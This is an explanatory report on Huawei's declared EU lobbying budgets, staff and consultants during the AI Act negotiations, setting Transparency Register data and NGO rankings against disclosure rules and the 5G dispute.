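# Huawei's declared EU lobbying spending during the AI Act negotiations

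## How the EU records lobbying, and when the AI Act was negotiated

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and consumer electronics, declared spending roughly €2 million to €3 million a year on lobbying the European Union's institutions around the time they prepared and negotiated the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. This was a large amount by the standards of EU lobbying. Because a company declares one total for all its EU lobbying, and Huawei was also lobbying on 5G networks and other subjects, the public record cannot show how much it spent on the AI Act.

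The declarations are in the Transparency Register, a public database where organisations that lobby the EU institutions enter their budgets, staff and interests. The European Parliament and European Commission set it up in 2011. Its current rules come from the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021*, which they signed with the Council of the European Union and which has been in force since 1 July 2021. The agreement defines lobbying broadly as any activity that aims to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making, including meetings, position papers, replies to public consultations, events and publicity campaigns. A company need not count submissions in a legal or administrative procedure, such as a competition case, or its answers when an institution directly asks it for facts or expertise. The second exemption could matter a good deal for a technical law, since officials often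 need a manufacturer's engineers to explain how a product works.

### What a company declares

A corporate group registers once, and its entry covers the parent company and the subsidiaries it controls. Under the Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, a company names the EU laws and policies it is trying to influence, if possible by their official titles. It also counts the people who lobby for it, paid or unpaid, and assigns each of them a share of working time (10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent). The register converts these shares into full-time equivalents (FTE), so two half-time lobbyists count as one. Headcount and FTE can therefore differ widely, and only FTE indicates the amount of effort.

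Companies do not have to split their staff or money between the laws on the list. A company that spent nine tenths of its budget on 5G and one tenth on AI would fill in the form the same way if the shares were reversed.

Under the 2021 agreement, companies that lobby for their own interests estimate their yearly lobbying costs and declare them as a band on a fixed grid, which runs from below €10,000 to €10 million or more. Bands are €250,000 wide between €1 million and €3 million (for example, €2,000,000 to €2,249,999) and €500,000 wide between €3 million and €7 million. Because costs can rise by more than €200,000 within one band, or cross into the next with a rise of one euro, small changes from year to year mean very little. Older entries could give a single amount instead. *Rising in the East* (Kergueno, 2019) reported that Huawei's entry in May 2019 gave €2,190,000. That amount was also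 the company's own estimate.

Registrants update their entries once a year, and the estimate must cover the most recent financial year for which the company has closed its accounts. If a company's financial year is the calendar year, an update made in spring 2022 covers the costs of 2021. Spending in the year the AI Act was proposed therefore appears in the following year's entry. A ranking of companies drawn up on a single day may compare different financial years.

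The register also covers lobbying through consultancies. A client names every lobbying firm it hires and gives a range for what it paid each one. In its own entry, the firm names the client, gives a range for the fee and lists the EU proposals it worked on for that client. This is the only place in the register that links a particular company's spending to specific proposals. One fee may cover several proposals, though, and the firm does not say how it divided its time among them.

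A company lists the trade associations it belongs to in the register, but work it does exclusively on an association's behalf counts as the association's lobbying. Kergueno found that in 2019 Huawei belonged to the 5G Infrastructure Association, as did its competitors Nokia and Ericsson. An association declares its spending in its own entry, and readers can't work out from the register how much of its lobbying any one member prompted.

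### Who checks an entry

Registrants are responsible for the accuracy of their entries. A Secretariat staffed by the three institutions monitors the entries, and the European Court of Auditors examined its work in a 2024 special report. In 2022 the Secretariat had the equivalent of ten full-time staff for more than 12,000 registrants. Between 2019 and 2022 it checked the data of an average of 34 per cent of registrants each year. Its software flagged entries with inconsistent data, but the auditors found that staff did not systematically use the flags when choosing whom to check. The auditors also found duplicate registrations and incomplete financial data.

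Anyone may complain about an entry if they give their name, supply evidence and write within a year of the alleged breach. The Secretariat then notifies the company, which has 20 working days to respond. If the complaint is mainly about inaccurate information and the company corrects it within that time, the Secretariat closes the case and the company stays in the register. Otherwise, the Secretariat can issue instructions and a formal warning, and eventually remove the entry. In serious cases, it can also bar the company from registering again for up to two years. It cannot impose a fine, whereas in Germany a lobbyist who deliberately files a false entry in the national register risks a fine of up to €50,000.

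The auditors report that the Secretariat removed an average of 990 registrants a year between 2019 and 2022, after quality checks or because they had missed an update. Only six removals followed a complaint and an investigation. According to the auditors' press release, reposted by CDE Almería under the title *Lobbying lawmakers*, the European Ombudsman found maladministration in the Secretariat's failure to carry out meaningful investigations. A figure's presence in the register is therefore weak evidence that anybody verified it, though none of this suggests that Huawei's figures were wrong.

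### What changed in 2021

The 2021 agreement made the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, a full partner. It also introduced what the institutions call conditionality, which requires lobbyists to register before doing certain things, such as meeting a commissioner. Although the agreement has "mandatory" in its title, registration remains formally voluntary, and each institution decides which activities require it. The Secretariat now also checks that applicants are eligible before publishing their entries, which previously went online as soon as they were submitted.

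For companies already in the register, including Huawei, the practical change was mainly a new form. Existing registrants had until 30 April 2022 to switch to it, and 87 per cent did so in time. Huawei's declarations for the AI Act years therefore fall under two sets of rules, so comparing them requires some care.

Older figures are also hard to find on the official website. When the Secretariat removed one lobbyist in 2020 and gave it a new number on its return a month later, the auditors found that its earlier record no longer appeared on the public site. Past declarations remain on the EU's open data portal, but many researchers instead use LobbyFacts, a database of past and present entries kept by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl.

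### The AI Act's timetable

The Commission opened the formal debate in February 2020 with its AI White Paper, a consultation document that set out options for regulation. It proposed the law on 21 April 2021. A further round of public feedback closed on 6 August 2021. It drew 304 responses, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The Council and the Parliament then each agreed a position before negotiating a common text with the Commission's help. The table lists these dates alongside the changes in lobbying rules and the main steps in the 5G dispute.

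| Date | AI Act | Lobbying rules and 5G |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | | EU countries and the Commission agree a "toolbox" of 5G security measures |
| February 2020 | Commission publishes the AI White Paper | |
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the law | |
| 1 July 2021 | | New register agreement takes effect |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its position | |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | |
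| 15 June 2023 | | Commission issues its statement on Huawei and ZTE |
| 1 November 2023 | | All members of Parliament must publish lobby meetings |
| December 2023 | Council and Parliament reach political agreement | |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | |
| 1 January 2025 | | Commission managers down to head of unit must publish lobby meetings |

### Which meetings the institutions published

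The Commission's 2014 rules on publishing meetings applied throughout this period. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 25 November 2014* (2014) required directors-general, who head its departments, to publish their meetings with lobbyists within two weeks. A parallel decision applied to commissioners and their cabinets, or private offices. Each notice gave the date, the place, the names of the official and the organisation, and the subject, often in a few words. Nobody had to publish minutes. The rules covered "bilateral" meetings arranged in advance, and the Commission counted video calls among these but not one-to-one telephone calls.

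The duty to publish meetings applied only down to the level of director-general. This was a serious gap for the AI Act, because more junior officials in the Commission's digital department largely drafted it. A lobbyist who wanted to change a definition had good reason to meet the head of unit or policy officer writing it, and the published lists did not cover such meetings. Journalists and campaigners could request documents about them under the EU's access rules, but this could work only if officials had kept a record.

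The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) extended the duty to disclose meetings with lobbyists to deputy directors-general, directors and heads of unit. It applied from 1 January 2025, too late for the AI Act, which had entered into force five months earlier. It also required them to publish minutes of these meetings, as the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) did for commissioners and cabinets. The old rules covered some 400 people, and the new ones added 1,100. Bion's *Von der Leyen II Commission adopts its internal working rules* attributes the second figure to Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament. The rules still do not cover policy officers without a management post.

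In the Parliament, the duty to disclose meetings with lobbyists at first applied only to committee chairs, rapporteurs (the members who steer a law through the house) and shadow rapporteurs (who follow it for the other political groups). For other members, disclosure was only recommended. The European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure* (2023) extended the duty to all members from 1 November 2023, including for meetings that their assistants attend for them. The Parliament had voted on its AI Act position well before that date, and the political agreement came about five weeks after it. An ordinary member who met a company in 2022 and then tabled an amendment the company favoured therefore had no duty to disclose the meeting.

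The Council published the least about lobbying meetings. Its own senior staff did not have to publish theirs. In 2021, member states promised to publish the meetings of their ambassadors to the EU and those ambassadors' deputies, but only while their country held the Council's rotating presidency and during the six months before. The promise did not cover the national diplomats who negotiated the AI Act line by line in working groups.

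A missing entry in these lists is therefore poor evidence that no meeting took place. The lists do record access to the top of the Commission fairly well.

### Huawei's business in Europe and the 5G dispute

Huawei sells European operators antennas, base stations and other mobile network equipment. It also sells phones, watches, cloud computing and inverters for solar power. The AI Act applies to any company that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever it is based, so it affects several parts of this business. The heaviest duties fall on high-risk AI, meaning uses that the Act permits only under specific legal requirements. In the final text, these include AI safety components used to run "critical digital infrastructure". The Commission's 2021 proposal had named road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not digital networks, so the scope of this category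 was unsettled and commercially important to a network supplier.

For most of those years, however, Huawei's more pressing problem in Brussels was that the United States was urging European governments to ban its equipment from 5G networks. The United States argued that a company based in China could expose them to spying or sabotage by the Chinese state. Huawei has consistently denied posing such a threat. When Kergueno wrote in May 2019, the Commission and the Parliament had stopped short of a ban and were calling for caution and security assessments. He counted 42 high-level meetings between Huawei and the Commission, ten of which explicitly mentioned 5G, and noted that others may have covered it under a vaguer heading.

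The EU's position then hardened. The January 2020 toolbox recommended that governments restrict "high-risk suppliers" (a phrase unrelated to high-risk AI), without naming any. On 15 June 2023, a day after the Parliament's vote on the AI Act, the Commission named Huawei and another Chinese manufacturer, ZTE. It said that they posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers, and that the member states which had restricted or excluded them were justified in doing so. It also said it would keep its own communications off networks that used their equipment. Huawei rejected the assessment.

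The dispute over 5G makes Huawei's lobbying figures harder to interpret, and it may have pushed them in opposite directions. A company facing exclusion from a major market has a reason to spend more on lobbying, but officials may also be less willing to meet it. Dovgalyuk (2023) linked worsening relations between China and the EU to a decline in direct lobbying, though she left the exact relationship to further research. Her master's thesis, *Stuck between Beijing and Brussels?*, covered nine Chinese companies and used register data from 2014 to 2022 and interviews. If she is right, a drop in Huawei's meetings during the AI Act negotiations could reflect the 5G dispute rather than less interest in AI rules.

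## What Huawei declared: budgets, staff and consultants

Huawei's declared lobbying budget dipped in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the AI Act, and its declared team shrank more sharply, by about half. Dovgalyuk compiled the most complete yearly figures, from the Transparency Register and LobbyFacts. A later staff figure comes from LobbyControl's analysis of Chinese technology companies, as reported in heise online's *LobbyControl*. Table cells are blank where neither source gives a figure.

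| Financial year | Cost band | Lobbyists | FTE | Parliament passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | 19 | 19 | 4 |
| 2020 | | 21 | 21 | 12 |
| 2021 | | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| 2022 | | | | |
| 2023 | | | | |
| 2024 | | | | |
| Latest entry in Dovgalyuk (September 2023) | €2,000,000–€2,249,999 | | | |
| Later entry, from heise online | | | 11 | |

The years in Dovgalyuk's table appear to be the financial years that the entries cover. For example, the table has a 2022 figure for the drone maker DJI, which joined the register only in May 2023.

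### The budget

Dovgalyuk gives €2,000,000 to €2,249,999 as Huawei's latest spending band but doesn't name the year. It is probably 2021, since she has no Huawei staff figures for 2022. The €2,190,000 that Kergueno found in May 2019 falls in the same band but must cover 2018 or an earlier year. According to heise online, Huawei has spent around €2 million to €3 million a year on lobbying in Brussels since 2012, long before the Commission proposed an AI law.

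Huawei's total declared spending therefore did not surge when the AI Act was proposed. We can infer little from this about how hard Huawei worked on the law, because a company with a permanent team in Brussels can reassign staff without spending more.

Dovgalyuk quotes the lower end of each band and warns that the ranges can distort the real amounts. She puts the yearly budget at between €2 million and €3 million, so it could have fallen by at most a third. If the latest band covers 2021, Huawei spent more per declared lobbyist after the cut than before, but the declarations do not show what the money was spent on.

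### The lobbying team

Huawei declared 10 lobbyists in 2015, 16 in both 2017 and 2018, and 21 in 2020. Dovgalyuk's text gives 23 lobbyists before the drop to 11, while her table gives 21. She does not explain the difference, but the team roughly halved either way. The figure of 19 for 2019 has some outside support. South China Morning Post's *Huawei employs more lobbyists in the EU than Google, Facebook, Microsoft* gives the same number, citing a 2021 report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl.

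Huawei's headcount and FTE were identical in every year from 2017 to 2021 for which Dovgalyuk has figures, so the company was declaring all its lobbyists as full-time. Other companies report more of a mix of full-time and part-time staff. LobbyFacts' *Ericsson*, for instance, lists eight people making up 5.25 FTE for 2023. Huawei may have counted only its dedicated public affairs staff and left out engineers or lawyers who helped occasionally, though nothing in the declarations confirms this. If it did, the figure would omit some of the people most useful on a technical law.

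The numbers also don't reflect the lobbyists' experience. Dovgalyuk found that Huawei's director of EU cybersecurity and public affairs had worked in a commissioner's cabinet. She also cites press reports that the company had recruited at least three former assistants to members of the European Parliament.

The number of Huawei's Parliament passes, which let lobbyists enter the Parliament's buildings, varied more erratically. Huawei had 12 in 2018, four in 2019, 12 again in 2020 and six in 2021. A pass makes it easier to meet members and their staff, but the totals don't show whether the passes were used, so these changes are a poor guide to lobbying activity.

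Huawei's declared lobbying team was largest in 2020, when the Commission consulted on its AI White Paper, and about half that size in 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. Exactly when the cut happened is uncertain, because the staff count filed with the 2021 costs may reflect departures in early 2022. Huawei may also have changed how it counted staff when it switched to the register's new form.

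LobbyControl's later figure was again 11. Its analysis probably dates from 2024 or early 2025, because it puts Huawei's Berlin budget at about €2.9 million, which matches the company's German declaration for 2023. Huawei may therefore have had a team of about this size throughout the negotiations between the Council and the Parliament, but figures for the years in between are missing.

### Why the team may have shrunk

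Dovgalyuk links the decline to the pressure on Huawei over 5G, which she says began in December 2018, when Canada arrested the company's chief financial officer at the request of the United States. The United States blacklisted Huawei the following year. The timing fits poorly, because Huawei's declared team grew in 2019 and again in 2020, while the pressure was building, and shrank only afterwards. Dovgalyuk also refers to a decrease in the team around 2017–2018, but her table shows 16 lobbyists in both years.

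Dovgalyuk's comparison with other Chinese companies offers better support for the idea that hostility towards particular products discouraged lobbying. ZTE, which also sells network equipment, and Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, cut their lobbying budgets too, while Alibaba and TikTok kept theirs steady or raised them. But nine companies are a small sample, and she describes the support as preliminary.

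She interviewed three outside experts and someone who worked for a Chinese company. That company was neither a critical infrastructure provider nor a social media platform, so it wasn't Huawei. The explanations therefore come from observers rather than from Huawei itself. One of the experts pointed out that the pandemic had disrupted lobbyists' personal contacts, which could have made a large Brussels team less useful in 2021.

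Dovgalyuk writes that Huawei moved some of its Brussels employees to Düsseldorf, where its German subsidiary has its seat. She relies on an interview with a Brussels-based expert and on press coverage from 2022. This is reasonable evidence of a move, but the move does not explain the lower staff count very well. A corporate group's entry covers its subsidiaries, so employees who kept lobbying the EU institutions from Düsseldorf should have stayed in the figures. The move could account for the fall if these employees took up other work, or if Huawei counted only those who remained in Brussels.

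The same expert also said that Huawei outsourced some of its lobbying. The declared fees provide a rough check on this claim.

### Consultancies, a law firm and associations

Dovgalyuk calculates that consultancies' share of Huawei's declared budget reached about 15 per cent, compared with about half at Alibaba and ZTE. On a budget of €2 million, that would be €300,000. Huawei therefore did most of its declared lobbying itself, and consultants paid €300,000 could hardly have replaced ten full-time employees. Declared payments to consultancies rose across the nine companies from about 2018 or 2019, but Dovgalyuk cautions that some companies may have left them out of earlier entries.

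Huawei was the only one of the nine to report using a law firm for lobbying. The firm, Alber & Geiger, calls itself a "political lobbying powerhouse" and has its own entry in the register. It publicly defended Huawei as a responsible business well integrated in the EU market. It also advised the company on the EU's directive on the security of network and information systems and on complying with the 5G security toolbox. Both files concerned cybersecurity, so this part of Huawei's outside help went to the dispute over its network equipment, not the AI Act.

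Huawei could also reach the EU institutions through industry associations. Dovgalyuk names BusinessEurope and DigitalEurope among the large ones that Huawei and other Chinese companies joined. One of her interviewees said the Commission prefers talking to such groups over single companies, although their members take longer to agree and often dilute the common position.

The German Marshall Fund's *Bribes and Backdoors*, citing the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money, reports that from 2019 Huawei joined more Brussels think tanks and lobby groups and paid them significantly more. Huawei's own team was still growing when this began, which suggests that the memberships at first supplemented its in-house lobbying rather than replacing it. They may have become more important after 2021, when Huawei had fewer employees to do the work. Companies do not have to declare how much they pay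 each association, so the register is not enough to confirm either point.

### What the EU figure may leave out

The largest doubt about Huawei's declared spending concerns advertising. In 2019, Huawei ran a campaign called #votefor5G, which linked the EU's success to the spread of 5G networks and was meant to win over the public and decision-makers. Kergueno, writing for the campaign group Transparency International EU, thought it had probably cost far more than Huawei had disclosed, but he gave no estimate. He said it was unclear whether companies had to report such campaigns.

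The 2021 agreement on the register narrowed that gap by covering publicity campaigns aimed at influencing EU policy, but a company must still judge whether a poster in Brussels is lobbying or ordinary marketing. One of Dovgalyuk's interviewees believed Huawei had also paid for opinion articles in Politico, but said this needed checking.

Legal advice is a second gap. Law firms need not report certain work, such as advising a client on compliance or representing it in a dispute, and Dovgalyuk notes that this broad exemption leaves them considerable leeway. A firm that explained to Huawei how the draft AI Act would apply to its products could treat this as legal advice. If the same lawyers then drafted an amendment for Huawei to send to the Parliament, they would be much closer to lobbying. Outsiders who see only the total cannot tell which work a company counted as lobbying.

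Separately from the declared spending, Belgian prosecutors are investigating whether Huawei bribed members of the European Parliament from 2021 onwards under cover of commercial lobbying, and the company says it has "zero tolerance" of corruption, according to Belga News Agency's *Huawei reiterates 'zero tolerance' for corruption amid EU bribery allegations*.

The EU figure also leaves out lobbying aimed only at national governments. Those governments negotiated the AI Act in the Council, so a company that persuaded a ministry in Berlin to change its position could affect the final text without approaching an EU official.

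### The German and Irish registers

Huawei's German subsidiary has declared its lobbying separately since February 2022 in the lobbying register of the German parliament and federal government. The figures below come from the German Bundestag's *Huawei Technologies Deutschland GmbH* (2023) and from later versions of that entry, dated January 2025, June 2025 and September 2026.

| Financial year | Declared costs | Lobbying staff | Memberships |
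|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2,380,001–€2,390,000 | 21–30 people | 22 |
| 2023 | €2,940,001–€2,950,000 | 2.90 FTE | 22 |
| 2024 | €2,240,001–€2,250,000 | 2.54 FTE | 21 |
| 2025 | €2,210,001–€2,220,000 | 2.48 FTE | 21 |

Staff numbers appear to collapse after 2022 because the unit changed from headcount to full-time equivalents (FTE). Most of the memberships are in German bodies, such as the digital industry association Bitkom and business forums linked to the two largest established parties, the CDU and the SPD. This list is separate from the one in Huawei's EU entry.

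In 2023, the German subsidiary declared about €1 million in lobbying spending per full-time equivalent. The EU-level figure is roughly €200,000, based on the latest spending band and a team of 11. Salaries can explain only a small part of the German sum. The subsidiary says its lobbying includes holding its own events and sponsoring others, which may account for much of the rest. The gap suggests that the two declarations measure different things, so they are a poor guide to whether Huawei put more effort into Berlin or Brussels.

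None of the four versions mentions the AI Act. The first lists only broad interests such as cybersecurity and digitalisation. The later ones list specific laws, mostly on network security, telecommunications and energy, but by then the AI Act negotiations were over. The omission is therefore weak evidence about what the subsidiary discussed with German officials between 2021 and 2023.

A consultancy working for Huawei's Belgian company filed a return in Ireland's public lobbying register. Lobbying.ie's *Skill Set Strategy Consultants* records between two and five informal communications and describes the activity as meetings in the European Parliament, but gives no sum of money. Huawei's Irish business has been in the same register since 18 September 2019, according to Lobbying.ie's *Huawei Ireland* (2019).

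Adding the national figures to the EU one gives a rough idea of scale, but the total is less exact than it looks because Huawei's EU costs alone are known only to within €250,000. In a similar calculation, LobbyControl put Huawei and TikTok's combined spending on lobbying in the EU and Germany at €6.39 million a year.

The same work may also appear in more than one declaration. Huawei's German subsidiary says it takes part in both German and European legislation, and its entry has listed the EU's Net-Zero Industry Act, a law to promote clean energy manufacturing, since January 2025. The consultancy Berlin Global Advisors declares work for the subsidiary on implementing that law in Germany, according to the German Bundestag's *Net-Zero Industry Act* (2026). If Huawei includes the consultancy's fee in its own costs, adding the two declarations together counts that fee twice.

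## How Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl ranked Huawei

Huawei ranked fifth among technology companies by declared EU lobbying spending in August 2021, four months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Bank, Duffy and colleagues (2021) based the ranking on register data in *The Lobby Network*, a report for Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. They counted 612 companies and associations that lobbied on the EU's digital policies and put their combined spending at just over €97 million a year. Huawei's €3 million placed it behind Google (€5.75 million), Facebook (€5.5 million), Microsoft (€5.25 million) and Apple (€3.5 million), and just ahead of Amazon (€2.75 million).

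Huawei therefore accounted for about 3 per cent of the sector's total, and about 9 per cent of the €32.75 million that the ten largest companies declared. Huawei was an exception among Chinese companies. Less than 1 per cent of the companies in the study had their head office in China or Hong Kong, and Alibaba declared only €600,000. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* that Chinese firms had so far invested less in EU lobbying than American ones.

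The €3 million figure probably covers 2019, because the study lists 19 FTE for Huawei, which matches the company's declaration for that year but not the one for 2020. If so, Huawei's fifth place is based on spending from before the Commission published its AI White Paper.

The ranking is also not specific to AI. Bank and colleagues focused mainly on two other laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulate online platforms. Huawei was not among the 15 organisations that met the Commission most often about those two laws, so a large "digital" budget did not necessarily go towards the most publicised digital laws.

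### How the groups arrived at their figures

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl searched the Transparency Register in April 2021 for companies that had declared an interest in the digital economy, and found 1,277. They kept those that provided digital technology or services, such as hardware, software and telecommunications. They left out most banks, consultancies and holding companies, as well as publishers, broadcasters and postal companies. They also checked a Forbes list of 100 digital companies and the membership lists of several trade associations for companies the search had missed.

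The €97 million total does not cover all 612 organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted 69 companies that work mainly in other sectors, such as Bayer and Bosch, but left their budgets out of the total. Another 84 companies had no register entry, and 18 organisations gave no spending figure. Huawei is a technology company by any reasonable definition, but its share of the total depends on which other organisations' budgets were included.

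Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used the lower end of each cost band, so a declaration of €2,000,000 to €2,249,999 counts as €2,000,000. The midpoint would be about €2,125,000, or 6 per cent more. The only exception is the band below €10,000, which they counted as €5,000.

This rule gives a cautious total, but it understates small companies' spending by a larger proportion than large companies'. A company in the band from €100,000 to €199,999 counts as €100,000, although the middle of the band is about €150,000. Since three quarters of the companies declared less than €200,000, the sector total is probably too low by a larger proportion than Huawei's figure is. Huawei's true share may therefore have been slightly under 3 per cent.

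The groups used the same rule in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023). They probably used it again in their October 2025 study, since the amounts reported from it, such as €7 million for Microsoft, are also the lower ends of bands.

The studies are easier to compare because they all use the same rule, but the sample grew from 612 organisations in 2021 to 651 in 2023 and, according to TechCentral.ie (2025), 733 in 2025. Total declared spending rose by about 56 per cent over those four years, while spending per organisation rose by only about 30 per cent.

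The bands also seem to have become wider at the top. Google's €5.75 million and Microsoft's €5.25 million in 2021 cannot be lower ends on the current grid, where bands at that level start at every half million. The Next Web's *Tech companies spend €113M per year on lobbying EU policies* (2023) gives €5.5 million for Google and €5 million for Microsoft two years later. The wider bands could explain both drops even if neither company cut its spending. Huawei's later fall, from €3 million to about €2 million, is too large to explain in this way.

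### Spending per lobbyist

Huawei had more lobbyists than any other company in the 2021 study, but it declared the least money per lobbyist of the ten biggest spenders. The last column of the table below shows each company's declared spending divided by its number of full-time equivalent (FTE) lobbyists.

| Company | Declared spending | FTE | Spending per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | €5.75 million | 5 | €1,150,000 |
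| Apple | €3.5 million | 4.5 | €778,000 |
| Microsoft | €5.25 million | 7.5 | €700,000 |
| Amazon | €2.75 million | 5 | €550,000 |
| Facebook | €5.5 million | 14 | €393,000 |
| IBM | €1.75 million | 6.75 | €259,000 |
| Vodafone | €1.75 million | 7.5 | €233,000 |
| Intel | €1.75 million | 8.25 | €212,000 |
| Qualcomm | €1.75 million | 9 | €194,000 |
| Huawei | €3 million | 19 | €158,000 |

The figure for Google uses the 5 full-time equivalent lobbyists given in the study's text. A chart in the study shows 5.5, which would lower the figure to about €1.05 million per lobbyist.

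Huawei's declared spending looks much less unusual beside that of Qualcomm, Intel and Vodafone, which also supply chips or networks, than beside Google's. The five American giants are the outliers. Huawei's spending per lobbyist was also close to the sector average. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports 699 full-time lobbyists for 2023, which is about €162,000 each on a total of €113 million.

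Part of the gap comes from consultancies, whose fees count toward a company's costs even though their staff are not included in its FTE. Bank and colleagues found that Google spent €1.28 million on 12 consultancies. Without that money, Google would still have spent about €890,000 per lobbyist. Apple spent about €1.3 million on consultancies, and excluding that amount lowers its spending per lobbyist from €778,000 to about €490,000.

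Qualcomm's figures are harder to believe. It spent nearly three quarters of its budget on consultancies, which left roughly €450,000 for nine full-time lobbyists, or €50,000 each. Even at the top of its cost band, it would have had less than €80,000 for each of them, and that money also had to cover its other lobbying costs. Companies may have different things in mind when they fill in the boxes for money and staff.

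Huawei's spending per full-time equivalent (FTE) could depend heavily on how it counted staff. It declared all 19 of its lobbyists as full-time, and if it had listed them at half their working time, the figure would have doubled to about €316,000. The figure also depends on what a company counts as a cost, since an advertising campaign raises spending without adding lobbyists. Pay may differ between companies, but they do not declare salaries separately.

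Low declared spending per lobbyist can also be a sign that a company has declared too little. In *The EU's lobby league table* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl questioned Nestlé's entry, which listed 8.5 full-time equivalent lobbyists on a budget of €400,000 to €499,999, or less than €60,000 each. Nestlé later added €850,000. If its team stayed the same size, this raised its spending to about €147,000 per lobbyist, slightly below Huawei's figure in 2021. The ratio alone therefore gives little reason to suspect Huawei's declaration.

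These ratios can also change quickly. LobbyControl's *Lobby expenses and number of lobbyists top 20 companies* gives later figures of €5.5 million and 8.7 FTE for Google, and €2.75 million and 11 FTE for Amazon. Google's spending per lobbyist fell to about €630,000 and Amazon's to €250,000, mainly because both companies declared more staff.

### Why Huawei fell in the rankings

Huawei lost its fifth place in 2023 and was outside the top ten by October 2025. The table shows its position in the three studies of the whole sector. The amounts for 2023 and 2025 are inferred from other figures.

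| Study | Sector total | Huawei's declared spending | Huawei's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | €97 million | €3 million | Fifth |
| September 2023 | €113 million | About €2 million | Probably joint seventh |
| October 2025 | €151 million | Probably €2 million or a little more at most | Outside the top ten |

LobbyControl's *Lobbying power of Amazon, Google and Co. continues to grow* reports that the chipmaker Qualcomm replaced Huawei in fifth place after raising its spending from €1.75 million to €4 million. It gives no amount for Huawei, but the groups collected their data in August 2023, and the latest spending band that Dovgalyuk recorded for Huawei a month later counts as €2 million under their rule.

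The total for the top ten supports this estimate. Meta (formerly Facebook), Apple, Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Amazon, Telefónica and Deutsche Telekom declared €36.25 million of the top ten's €40 million, leaving about €2 million each for the other two companies. Techzine's *Big Tech boosts lobbies to European Union significantly* lists Huawei among the biggest spenders. At €2 million, Huawei would have been level with Telefónica and Deutsche Telekom and behind Amazon.

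Huawei fell in the ranking both because it spent less and because others spent more. Qualcomm would have overtaken it even if Huawei had kept its budget at €3 million. Amazon declared the same €2.75 million as in 2021, so Huawei dropped behind it only because it cut its own spending. Huawei's share of the sector total fell from about 3.1 to 1.8 per cent. With an unchanged budget, its share would have been about 2.6 per cent, so roughly two thirds of the decline came from its own cut.

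The same was probably true in 2025. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) lists the ten biggest spenders as Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Qualcomm, Google, DigitalEurope, Telefónica, Intel and Samsung, which together spent €49 million. DigitalEurope is a trade association, so this list is not quite comparable with the 2021 ranking, which covered only companies.

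Meta declared €10 million, Microsoft and Apple €7 million each, and Amazon about €7 million, up €4.2 million in two years. If Google and Qualcomm declared at least as much as in 2023, the remaining four organisations averaged no more than about €2.1 million. Huawei would have comfortably made this list with the €3 million it declared in 2021, but would have been close to the cut-off with €2 million.

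Recent arrivals in Brussels also added to the sector's total lobbying spending. Stieffatre (2025), in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, mentions the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. Their budgets reduce Huawei's share of the total but don't necessarily change its rank.

### The 2024 study of Chinese companies

LobbyControl also studied Chinese technology companies separately, and Table.Media's *Lobby study* (2024) covered that study on 19 August 2024. The study reported that Huawei and TikTok together spent €6.39 million a year on lobbying in the EU and Germany. According to heise online, TikTok spent €1.25 million in Brussels and €200,000 in Germany, while Huawei's Berlin office had a budget of about €2.9 million. Subtracting these amounts leaves about €2 million for Huawei's EU lobbying, the same as in 2023.

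Huawei thus accounted for more than three quarters of the €6.39 million and spent well over half of its share in Germany. The EU rankings exclude this German spending. Other Chinese companies spent much less. Alibaba and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, together spent around €1 million in Brussels and €120,000 in Berlin, and the search engine company Baidu appeared in neither register.

LobbyControl described Chinese technology companies as increasingly active and extremely influential. TikTok's spending in Brussels rose from about €400,000 in 2019 to €1.25 million, but Huawei's lobbying budget there was about a third smaller than in the groups' 2021 study, and it had eight fewer full-time lobbyists. LobbyControl considered Chinese lobbying still manageable compared with that of Google, Amazon and Meta, which together spent €19.5 million a year in Brussels.

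The argument that Huawei has influence depends more on activities that a budget ranking captures poorly. LobbyControl found that Huawei and TikTok worked with think tanks in Brussels and did not disclose some of these connections. The two companies also hired agencies such as Brunswick and FTI Consulting. In Berlin, a Huawei lobbyist co-founded the China Bridge, an association that LobbyControl described as a forum for Chinese technology companies. According to the study, the Chinese embassies in Berlin and Brussels also played an important role. This is evidence of access and contacts, but it does not establish that Huawei changed any particular EU decision.

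### The league tables and the groups' warnings

Since February 2025, the two groups have also published league tables of companies and associations from all industries that declare at least €1 million in lobbying spending. The 2025 table listed 162, with combined spending of at least €343 million. By May 2026 there were 173, with combined spending of €381.75 million, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026).

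The two briefings do not single out Huawei. A budget of €2 million would put it in both tables, though well below the leading technology companies. The 23 technology organisations in the 2026 table declared €73 million, an average of about €3.2 million. Meta declared at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million and Apple €8 million. The number of technology organisations in the table had not grown since 2020, so the growth at the top came from larger budgets rather than newcomers. A company that kept its budget at €2 million would have fallen steadily further behind.

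Both groups campaign for tighter lobbying rules and a legally binding register, and large totals help their case. But they are open about the weaknesses of the data. Bank and colleagues warned that the register had few checks, contained outdated entries and omitted national lobbying, though they still considered it the best source available. Because of these weaknesses, the groups' league tables refer to "declared" rather than actual spending.

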